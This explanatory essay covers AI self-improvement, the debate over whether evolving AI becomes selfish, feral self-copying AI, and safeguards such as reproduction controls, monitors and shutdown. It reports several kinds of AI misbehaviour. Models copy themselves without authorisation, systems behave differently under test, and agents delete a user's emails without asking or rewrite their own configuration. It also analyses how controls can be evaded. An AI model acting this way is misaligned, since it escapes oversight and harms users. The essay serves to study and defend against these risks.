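The largest feedback loop runs through AI companies, which use their current models to help develop the next ones. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026) that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also noted that the companies do not report systematically on how much of their progress comes from AI. A month earlier, OpenAI said that "Fully autonomous [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

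Most figures for partial automation come from the companies themselves. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports Anthropic's June 2026 statement that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, and that its engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic said these numbers probably overstate the real gain. More code does not mean proportionately more progress, because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for the results.

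Progress per year is a better measure. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI would speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point, and invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the claim. There was reason to want an outside opinion, because in May METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

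After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR estimated on 5 November that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Its best guess was that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading of those figures, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

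Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports several warnings from METR. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times when more kinds of uncertainty are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster than it is. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times.

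Outsiders cannot check the most important step. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful in judging how much of the acceleration came from AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the 80 per cent figure is still an expert judgement that readers must take on trust. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draws attention to the timing, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

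The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The same post quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own threshold. That would overturn the company's August position, and Anthropic has promised its own analysis.

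A doubled pace doesn't by itself show runaway growth, because a new tool can double the speed of research once and then bring no further acceleration. In the growth model, that would raise k and leave the exponent unchanged. To detect runaway growth, researchers would need to see whether each better model speeds up the work more than the last one did. Anthropic's own earlier estimates, at least 1.5 and then 1.7 times, look like a rising series, but the estimates cover overlapping periods. METR's was also higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

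Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. METR found that research at Anthropic advances mainly through people working with AI, not through AI working alone. The system that is speeding up therefore includes the company's staff, computers and money, and people can still slow it down by changing what they do. Their ability to do so may become harder to rely on. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a November 2026 document in which OpenAI itself rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

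### How this differs from evolving robots

Software does not always evolve faster than robots. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks to produce 80 agents, or roughly one every four hours. The Cambridge arm built 100 crawlers per run. The coding agents are closer to dangerous self-improvement because of what each change can do, not how quickly the changes come.

The crawlers had one behaviour, which evolution adjusted. A coding agent starts with everything its language model can do, including planning and explaining how computer networks work. This undermines the argument that a narrow task keeps a system harmless, because selection for fixing software only has to make better use of the planning ability the agent already has.

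Software is also easier to copy than a robot, since a child is a set of files. But the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on language models that companies ran and provided over the internet. An escaped copy would have stopped working as soon as the company cut off its access. The model was an essential part that the agents could not make, like the computer chip in a self-replicating robot. A copy that carried its own model would need only a powerful enough computer.

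The two kinds of system can also be combined. In *Hyperagents*, one task was to write the reward that a simulated robot learns from, and the programs became better at it. A robot trained this way is as bounded as the crawler because it gains no ability to improve itself. The program that trains it does gain that ability and can apply what it learns to the next robot, so an inspection of the robot alone would miss the self-improvement.

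## Is AI evolution bred by people or running wild?

People wrote the tests that determined which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine had descendants, much as a farmer decides which cows to breed. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about whether this kind of control keeps AI tame as it evolves, and how easily people could lose that control.

### Hendrycks: competition rewards selfish AI

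The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape advanced AI and make it selfish. A system is selfish in this sense if it behaves in ways that help it survive and spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has intentions.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarise Hendrycks's case before answering it. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because AI systems differ, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. He argues that companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents and hand them more and more decisions. He expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. Among animals, cooperation evolves mainly between relatives or between individuals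 that can return favours, and he doubts that either basis for cooperation would exist between people and far more capable machines.

In a hypothetical market, 1 per cent of AI sales agents sometimes mislead customers, and companies copy these agents 5 per cent more often than honest ones because they earn more. The misleading agents will make up half the market after about 94 rounds of copying. But if companies also find and delete 10 per cent of them in every round, the ratio of misleading to honest agents falls by 5.5 per cent a round, and they gradually disappear. Deleting just under 5 per cent a round would cancel their advantage. The misleading agents therefore spread only if companies can't recognise enough of them or don't want to remove them.

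### Boudry and Friederich: breeding need not produce selfishness

Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But they object that Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow from this minimal definition, because it holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors.

To tell such cases apart, Boudry and Friederich use the "Darwinian spaces" from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, which place evolving populations along several scales, such as how accurately they copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Wild rabbits are close to the typical Darwinian case, and AI is further from it. Developers borrow from rivals as well as from their own earlier systems, so lines of descent become tangled. They also make large changes with some idea of what the results will be. For Boudry and Friederich,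 the biggest difference is that people choose which versions to keep.

They call this domestication, meaning that people control reproduction. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. The Cambridge crawlers were fully domesticated, since only the laboratory's arm could build their offspring. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

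A domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also cite an extreme case imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, a walled "Robotic Park" where millions of robots battle for control of a factory. The winners program the factory's 3D printers to make their offspring. Boudry and Friederich agree that many generations of this contest would probably produce machines that resist being switched off.

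Boudry and Friederich deny that an ordinary market works like Robotic Park. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. But passengers avoid unsafe airlines because they could die in a crash. A company that buys a misleading AI sales agent may profit while its customers are harmed, so regulators or courts would have to apply the pressure that passengers apply to airlines. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has far more uses and its inner workings are opaque.

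### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry: people breed AI for the wrong trait

In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness function and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and survival alone determines which are selected. Müller and his colleagues use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think current research may soon produce such systems.

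Their main objection to the domestication argument is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that human control depends on. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts this with breeding that left people in control of the animals. It also uses the rabies virus to argue that an organism can manipulate a far more intelligent one, so evolving AI might become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

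People selected dogs for tameness, which affects control, so the contrast with farming is too simple. But another biological finding supports the objection. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reports that many domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, which biologists attribute partly to selection for docility. AI developers want both more obedience and more intelligence, and the history of livestock offers little evidence about whether they can keep getting both.

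Boudry's comparison with chess programs does little to answer this, but his argument is stronger when applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller and his co-authors describe that system as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. However, people chose its programming tests, and no agent reproduced outside the experiment, so it was still a breeder scenario.

### Many breeders, none of whom can stop the others

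Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, whose parameters its developer has published. Even if the developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal may select versions good at breaking into computers.

Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners created today's crops and breeds without a central plan, and their different tastes made the breeds diverge. He thinks varied human selectors make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type. If somebody breeds AI for fraud, the harm comes from that person's intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs an addictive cigarette.

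Breeders with different tastes can still produce the same trait if nearly all of them reward it. Dogs vary widely in size and shape, but most are tame. If users of every kind preferred agents that finished long jobs without asking permission, independence would spread among agents that otherwise differed.

In his reply, Boudry also gives up much of what made domestication reassuring. People still do the selecting, but while one laboratory can stop its own breeding programme, no single breeder can stop thousands of others or recall every copy of a published model.

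### Testing what an AI does

The two sides continued the argument in letters to the journal PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even breeding under full human control can go wrong. As AI becomes more complex, people can judge it only by its outward behaviour (its phenotype), and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Passing such tests cannot prove that a system will never fail. If it passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean trials, the rate could still be as high as about three failures per million uses. At that rate, a system used a billion times a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which would be false for a system that behaves differently under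 test.

Boudry accepts that testing outward behaviour carries some risk, but says that breeders always worked this way until recently. They selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already conceded that such breeding sometimes failed, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. But a fault in a widely used AI model is present in every copy at once, whereas a bad potato harms the people who eat it. The history of breeding supports Boudry's claim that selection can work without understanding the mechanism, but it provides little evidence about failures on that scale.

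### When the AI does the selecting

Besides being bred by people or running wild, AI could direct its own evolution. Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI capable of redesigning itself would probably plan the changes instead of leaving them to chance. They infer that such evolution would not be blind and so would give no special reason to expect selfishness, though they don't claim that it would be safe.

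*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this third case under the name agent-directed evolution. Individuals in the model generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, a population adapts faster this way than through inherited learning, which is faster than natural selection alone.

The model also shows what happens if the evaluation is wrong. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and only individuals that chose it reproduce. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members choose that action. If a share f choose it instead, the lineage's loss of growth per generation is

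R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Suppose that p is 0.8 but a faulty evaluator rewards an even split, so f settles at 0.5. R is then 0.19, so the lineage typically grows about 18 per cent more slowly in each generation than it could. Generating more variants only brings the lineage to the wrong split sooner, while its measured score keeps improving.

Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, because lineages closer to the right split outgrow the others. But the environment in their model rewards what the designers intended. An open computer network might instead reward whatever copies itself most and is hardest to delete. Selection there could correct a faulty evaluator and still move the population further from what people want.

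### Does a deceptive model have anything to gain?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also say that AI systems are already skilled at deception, which makes it harder for breeders to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks this misuses the word "deception". A moth with false eyes on its wings knows nothing about deception, but its genes spread because the pattern fools birds. He argues that once a company has released a language model, the model's further spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. It produces deceptive text because it learned from human writing, just as it can write a love letter without being in love.

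Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. This is clearly right about immediate harm, since the victim of a false statement loses just as much if the speaker had no stake in it. Boudry's distinction matters over many generations, because evolution will make deception more common only if it helps deceptive versions leave more copies.

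Developers could create that advantage by accident. Boudry says deception currently counts against a model because AI companies retrain models that show it. But companies can respond only to deception they notice. Rice farmers had a similar problem with a weed called barnyard grass. They pulled up the plants they recognised, and the weed evolved to look like rice. The Avida programs that stopped replicating during Charles Ofria's tests benefited in the same way, because passing the test kept them in the population.

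Boudry and Friederich had argued that such explanations risk being circular, since an AI would hide its selfishness from breeders only if it was already selfish. That objection applies to an AI that plans to deceive, but not to the weed or the Avida programs, which had no intentions. Their stronger objection is that deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, warn that deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist, recombine and be selected across deployments.

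### Precaution and the comparison with Wuhan

Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. They find it alarming that their intuitions agree with Hendrycks's, but this agreement is weak evidence because they had read his work and used it in their argument.

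Boudry objects that the precautionary principle covers the risks of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. He accepts that a narrower rule might apply to catastrophic and irreversible dangers. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, so the dispute over precaution matters mainly for measures that would also restrict ordinary AI development.

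In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry answered that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over hundreds of millions of years, while AI has been domesticated throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They meant that people already knew every conceivable route by which new animal diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

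Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed every route in advance, and notes that many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. His objection to "every" is fair, but regulators don't need to predict the exact virus to reduce the risk, and Boudry agrees that banning wet markets selling exotic animals would have been sensible. His original point, that AI has no long history in the wild, is more relevant to how close the danger is.

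### What self-copying AI still lacks

A long history in the wild would matter less if AI systems acquired the necessary abilities in other ways. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that AI systems could copy themselves without explicit instructions, and a 2026 finding that language models could do so without authorisation. Agents also reached external systems in 2026, as in the break-in at Hugging Face that Boudry's readers raised.

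Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying did not evolve, but say it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. The table compares this copying with other systems on whether they meet Lewontin's conditions and who controls the process.

| System | Variation | Differences in reproduction | Heredity | Who selects? | Who copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | Yes | Yes | Yes | People | The dogs, when people let them |
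| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tests that people chose | A program that people run |
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survival in a simulated computer | The programs themselves |
| Most computer viruses | No | Yes | Yes | Users and antivirus software, by what they miss | The viruses themselves |
| AI models that copied themselves in tests | Not established | Not established | Yes, if the copy is complete | Nobody | The models themselves |

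A complete copy of a model inherits its parameters, so successful copying satisfies heredity. Copying alone does not meet the other two conditions, as was also true of the Molecubes. Breaking into an outside system meets none of the three, although it might give a copy somewhere to run.

The missing conditions may not be hard to meet. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or keeps notes could pass the changes to its copies, and some copies might then survive longer than others. A wild population would also need a reproduction number above 1, which means the agents would have to find enough computing power to multiply faster than people deleted them. Copying once in a test falls far short of that, but it removes one obstacle.

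### What happens when domesticated species escape

Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution of capable AI would be dangerous. Boudry even thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, reproducing without human control after an accident or a deliberate release. Biologists have studied what happens when domestic animals and plants go feral.

In a review, Gering and colleagues found that going feral does not simply reverse domestication. For example, farmers selected rice that holds on to its seeds until harvest. Weedy rice in the United States has regained the ability to scatter its seeds, but through changes in different parts of the genome from the main one that farmers had altered. Feral roosters are more fearful, aggressive and alert to predators than domestic ones, but most studies of feral mammals found that their brains had not grown back to wild size.

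One of Boudry's readers suggested that AI selected for docility might stay fairly docile after an escape, just as feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into them. It would also have no wild ancestor to revert to. This is plausible for the first generations, but if docile copies let people delete them and others did not, selection would steadily remove the docile ones.

Breeding can also equip a species for life in the wild. Gering and colleagues suspect that genes for fast growth and high fertility, which farmers favoured for their own reasons, often help feral populations establish themselves. The equivalent in AI would be the ability to write code and operate computers. This weakens Boudry's answer to the Wuhan comparison, because companies may already have bred into AI some of the abilities that a virus had to evolve in the wild.

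Escaped species often interbreed with others. Of 23 plants that became weeds or invasive species after domestication, about half had mixed ancestry. California wild radish, a cross between the crop and a related weed, has displaced both its parents. Software can mix even more freely. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports the idea that an AI could work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find and add the code for them, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich treat such borrowing as a reason to think AI less typically Darwinian, but AI that borrows this way may still adapt faster.

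The comparison has limits. Gering and colleagues note that many studies compared feral animals with domestic ones that were not their ancestors, so some of the differences may have other causes. Animals also can't rewrite their own genes.

### Could people survive wild AI?

Boudry thinks feral AI would be very hard to eradicate but would not end the world. He expects a continuing arms race, like the one against computer viruses, with obedient AI helping to hunt down feral AI. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected. In nature, too, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators rarely eat all their prey.

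Computer viruses have existed for decades without causing a catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence that a population of capable AI agents wouldn't cause one. Most viruses do not evolve, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say, and people write the new ones. A capable AI agent might also study the defences it meets and devise a new plan, which a virus can't do.

Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, partly because a parasite that depends on one species dies out with it. A parasite also spreads less easily as its host becomes rare. Hosts are less protected if the parasite can live on other species. Rabies kills almost every animal that develops symptoms, but the virus survives because it can infect many kinds of mammal.

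Feral AI would at first depend on people, who make its chips and run its power stations. If it destroyed the economy, it would soon run out of working computers. This dependence would not fully protect people, because evolution has no foresight and a population can destroy the resources it lives on. The protection would also end if machines could build and maintain their own hardware, so much would depend on this ability, called closure, as it does for self-replicating robots.

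An independent population would be more like a competitor than a parasite. In its announcement, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that AI and humanity share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. That isn't certain, because people might keep its numbers down indefinitely. But competitors sometimes wipe each other out, even without hostility. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria released oxygen into the air, which was probably poisonous to much of the life around them.

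Boudry mentions another exception in a footnote: early humans drove several species of large animal to extinction. He argues that those animals were much less intelligent than humans, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people. His defence therefore works only if the domesticated systems stay loyal and roughly as capable as the feral ones, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt.

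Defenders would also have to beat wild AI every time, because one defeat would be permanent. If each serious outbreak had a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 outbreaks would be about 63 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance per outbreak, and it may be far lower than 1 per cent.

Boudry thinks feral AI could become an existential risk only if it improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond. Machines that no longer needed people might also displace humanity slowly. But he is probably right that feral AI of limited ability, running on computers people own, would not threaten humanity's survival. It could still persist for decades, like a disease nobody can eradicate, and cause great harm.

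### A joint human and AI individual

Both sides of the dispute assume that people and AI are separate populations, one of which may control or outcompete the other. Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) considers a different outcome, in which the two merge into one evolutionary individual. Something similar happened when one ancient microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, and they now reproduce only as part of the cell.

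Rainey argues that the conditions for people and AI to evolve as a unit are close to being met. People and their AI devices would have to keep adapting to each other in ways that affected how many children people had or how well those children survived. Parents would also have to pass the relationship on, which they could do by copying data from their own devices to their children's. A family's AI might, for example, learn over several generations which treatments suited an inherited illness. Selection could then favour some combinations of family and AI over others. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) develops the same idea and presents it as more speculative than current AI safety concerns.

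If an AI could spread only through its family's children, it would do well only when the family did. Most software spreads much more freely. A human generation takes decades, but a version of the AI that persuaded neighbours to install it could multiply within days, even if it harmed the family it came from. Unless the partnership prevented copying outside the family, the AI's evolution would soon stop depending on the family's success.

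## Which safeguards would keep an evolving system bounded?

Eiben and colleagues propose control over copying as the main safeguard for evolving robots. The same control would decide whether a family's AI kept evolving with the family. They add several other measures and point out ways the robots might escape them.

### Controls on building each robot

Under their main proposal, robots could reproduce only through one or a few centres, which would build every new robot, test it before release, and limit how many they built each day. A daily limit rules out exponential growth. A centre that builds ten robots a day adds 3,650 a year, whether there are a hundred robots outside or a million. If each robot lasts two years on average, the population levels off at about 7,300. The operators could also end reproduction at once by shutting the centre down, though that would not stop the robots already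 outside.

The limit holds only if the robots cannot reproduce anywhere else and the operators do not raise it. A company that earns money from each robot might want to raise it. Extra centres would also weaken control. According to Digital Trends, the Autonomous Robot Evolution team planned to publish its work so that others could build similar facilities. Each facility would have its own switch and operator, and no operator could stop the others.

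A centre can also reject a design before building it. Eiben and colleagues suggest examining each new genotype and destroying any that fails a safety test. The Cambridge software similarly discarded crawlers that would have toppled during assembly. Inspection works well for features that engineers can calculate from the genotype, such as weight or the number of motors, but much less well for behaviour, which also depends on the surroundings. Nobody reading the genotype of Bird and Layzell's circuit would have expected it to act as a radio. Stored genotypes are still useful after an accident, because a complete family tree lets operators find every robot that may have inherited the fault.

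As a backup, people could control the supply of a part that every robot needs, such as a computer chip. This would stop robots from reproducing outside the centre only if they could not make the part, salvage it or use a substitute.

Eiben and colleagues would also use simulations to predict where a population was heading, so that people could intervene early. Robots can record their messages, sensor readings and internal processes, which makes them easier to study than wild animals. But Eiben and colleagues say that predicting a real evolving population is not yet possible, and that some of its behaviour may be unpredictable in principle. They argue that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being right in every detail. Weather forecasters, however, can check their methods against many years of records, and a storm does not change in response to the forecast. If people use predictions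 to decide which robots to stop, dangerous robots that the predictions miss will leave more offspring.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a way to test, with few resources, how well simulated results carry over to reality. Researchers would evolve designs in a crude simulation, then try them in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. This could expose some mistakes quickly, but not errors that both simulations share.

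Designers could also build values into the robots, such as not wanting to reproduce outside the centre. Mutation can remove a value as easily as any other trait, and the small risk at each birth adds up over the generations, as it does when software agents retrain themselves. The value will disappear faster if robots without it leave more offspring. Eiben and colleagues therefore want the centre to screen every newborn robot, which they say would require new technology. The screening would also have to avoid the problem Charles Ofria had with Avida, where some programs evolved to behave differently during the test.

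Eiben and colleagues think robots are more likely to stop sharing their data than to find a new way to reproduce. They propose a compulsory recorder in every robot, like the flight recorder in an aircraft. If the centre where robots are built installs the recorder regardless of genotype, mutation cannot remove it. For the same reason, other safeguards are safer in the equipment that builds the robots than in the code that evolves.

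### Reluctance to use the switch

An off switch also works only if somebody is willing to press it. Eiben and colleagues warn that people may grow fond of robots, especially those with big eyes, appealing sounds or certain ways of moving. Someone might give such a robot extra energy, let it reproduce, or refuse to turn it off. The appealing features would then spread, even if no robot understood why people liked them. Suppose operators scrap 10 per cent of ordinary robots each month but only 5 per cent of the appealing ones. After a year, 28 per cent of the ordinary robots and 54 per cent of the appealing ones would remain.

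People may also hesitate to shut down an evolving robot population for moral reasons. A population that reproduces and evolves has some features of life, and Eiben and colleagues ask whether shutting it down would be more like turning off a machine or killing an animal. They do not settle the question but note that such doubts could limit human control. Operators could reduce the problem by agreeing on shutdown conditions before they build the first robot.

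Somebody must also be responsible for the decision. Eiben and colleagues adopt a standard from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The standard requires a system to follow human interests, and at least one person to understand how the system works and its moral significance. Eiben's group thinks robot evolution does not yet meet the second requirement.

### Why an imperfect control selects for resistance

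Suppose 1,000 robots can reproduce in the open. Each makes four copies, and a control destroys 99 per cent of the copies before they reproduce. The reproduction number R is then 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The robots leave about 40 successors, those leave one or two, and the population soon dies out.

Suppose that one copy in 10,000 has a heritable change that lets it survive the control half the time. For these robots, R is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so a line that becomes established grows to about a million robots after 20 generations. The original population makes about 4,170 copies before it dies out. The chance that at least one of them founds a lasting resistant line is about 17 per cent, or about 85 per cent if the population starts with 10,000 robots instead of 1,000.

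By removing nearly all the robots, the control favours any that can get past it. Resistant robots leave 50 times as many successors as ordinary ones, whereas both kinds would each leave four if there were no control. Weeds evolve resistance to herbicides in the same way.

Preventing copying is therefore much safer than destroying copies afterwards. If the operators stop all reproduction after the first 100 copies, the chance that a resistant robot exists is only about 1 per cent. Over the full 4,170 copies, the chance is about 34 per cent. Eiben and colleagues expect people to have to keep adjusting their controls to stay ahead of the robots, but that need arises only once the robots are reproducing.

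Using several controls helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a robot needs a separate mutation to resist each of two controls, and each mutation occurs in one copy in 10,000. About one copy in 100 million will then have both. But if both controls rely on the same radio signal from the robot, a single fault in its transmitter could disable both.

Genetic engineers use a version of the controlled ingredient when they alter bacteria to depend on a nutrient that only the laboratory supplies. They measure how well this works by the escape rate, which is the share of cells that can grow without the nutrient. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so if the escape rate were one in 100 million, about 10,000 of them would no longer need the nutrient. If the bacteria depended on two such nutrients, and escaping each dependence took a separate mutation, the combined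 rate would be one in 10¹⁶. A litre would then have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing even one escaped cell.

This safeguard is easier to test in bacteria than in robots, because a laboratory can put a trillion bacteria in a dish without the nutrient they need and count the survivors. Nobody can test a trillion robots, and even if 1,000 tests produced no escapes, the true escape rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. Both kinds of test also apply only to the environment in which they were run. Outside it, bacteria may find the nutrient in soil and robots may find spare parts in a city.

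### Creativity against control in software

Software designers face a similar conflict, because the more freely a program searches, the less they can predict about what it will find. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, so they discover a great deal, possibly including new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, and progress slows. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know how to get most of the benefits of the first society with little of the risk.

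Examples from biology support keeping people in charge of selection. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to breed bees that made more honey led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. A likely reason for the difference is that the fox breeders chose the parents of every generation, while nobody could choose which toads bred. These examples do not show that software would be as easy to tame as foxes.

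Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments to find out how much control is possible. Researchers could run an open-ended search for a while, make several copies of it, and see how far the copies diverge. They could also try to find as many new ways for a simulated robot to move as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. The second experiment is hard because the program has to rule out dangerous designs before testing them. Evolution normally filters out bad designs by testing them, which is harmless in a simulated maze but not in a chemical plant. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that they offer few firm recommendations.

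Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety has to come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents, and that a single safety check cannot provide it. They define the estimated risk of a future product A, such as a design or a program, as

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

where h(A) is the harm it would do and Mₜ is what an observer has learned by time t. (This R is a risk, not a reproduction number.) The product is acceptable if its risk is no greater than a chosen limit ε. A certificate fails if the observer finds one product acceptable but a later one from the same system exceeds the limit.

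Inspectors might approve a program that designs new glues after examining its first 500 glues, but a year later it might be working with toxic chemicals they never considered. The formula describes how a certificate can fail, but does not show that it must. AlphaGo, for example, kept surprising people without becoming dangerous.

Sheth and colleagues also cite recent accidents with OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. In one, an agent working through a user's email compressed its memory and lost an instruction to ask before acting. It began deleting messages, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. These are second-hand reports of single incidents, but they fit Eiben and colleagues' concern that a built-in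 value can disappear unless somebody keeps checking it. They also suggest that a safety rule should be stored where the agent cannot edit or forget it.

Among other remedies, Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search close to behaviour already known to be safe and limiting how much each product may differ from the last. Small changes can still add up to a large one. If every version of a program may be 1 per cent more capable than the one before, the hundredth successor can be 2.7 times as capable as the original. Inspectors therefore also need to compare new versions with a fixed starting point.

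Sheth and colleagues suggest that lightweight automatic monitors check everything an evolving system produces and pass anything suspicious to more careful reviewers. If a system produces 1,000 designs a day and people can examine only 50, some arrangement like this is unavoidable. But selection may favour dangerous designs that the monitors fail to flag, so Sheth and colleagues also want the monitors to keep adapting.

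They claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. They do not prove this, and a better automatic checker could presumably make a system safer without slowing it down. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, when the capacity for checking is fixed, a system that produces new things faster leaves less time to examine each one.

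Some critics think constraining open-ended systems would remove what makes them useful. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want broad limits on development, and that finding risks early could prevent harsher rules after an accident. They would accept weaker guarantees in art or games than in medicine or robotics.

### Can an isolated system stay safe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a stronger claim. They say that a society of AI agents cannot evolve continuously, remain completely isolated and preserve its safety all at the same time. Their theory covers agents that retrain on text they have generated themselves, and it depends on four assumptions:

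- Isolation: after the start, no new information about human standards of safety reaches the agents.
- Limited samples: in each round, the agents learn only from N pieces of their own text.
- Local upkeep: if none of those pieces resembles a certain behaviour, retraining tends to make the behaviour rarer.
- Rarity: at some stage, an important kind of safe behaviour becomes so rare that a round of N samples can easily miss it.

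If a behaviour appears in each piece of text with probability p, the chance that it is missing from a round of N pieces is (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose one piece in 10,000 contains a refusal to help with poison, and each round uses 10,000 pieces. About 37 per cent of rounds will contain no such refusal. After a round without one, these refusals tend to become rarer, which makes them more likely to be missing from the next round.

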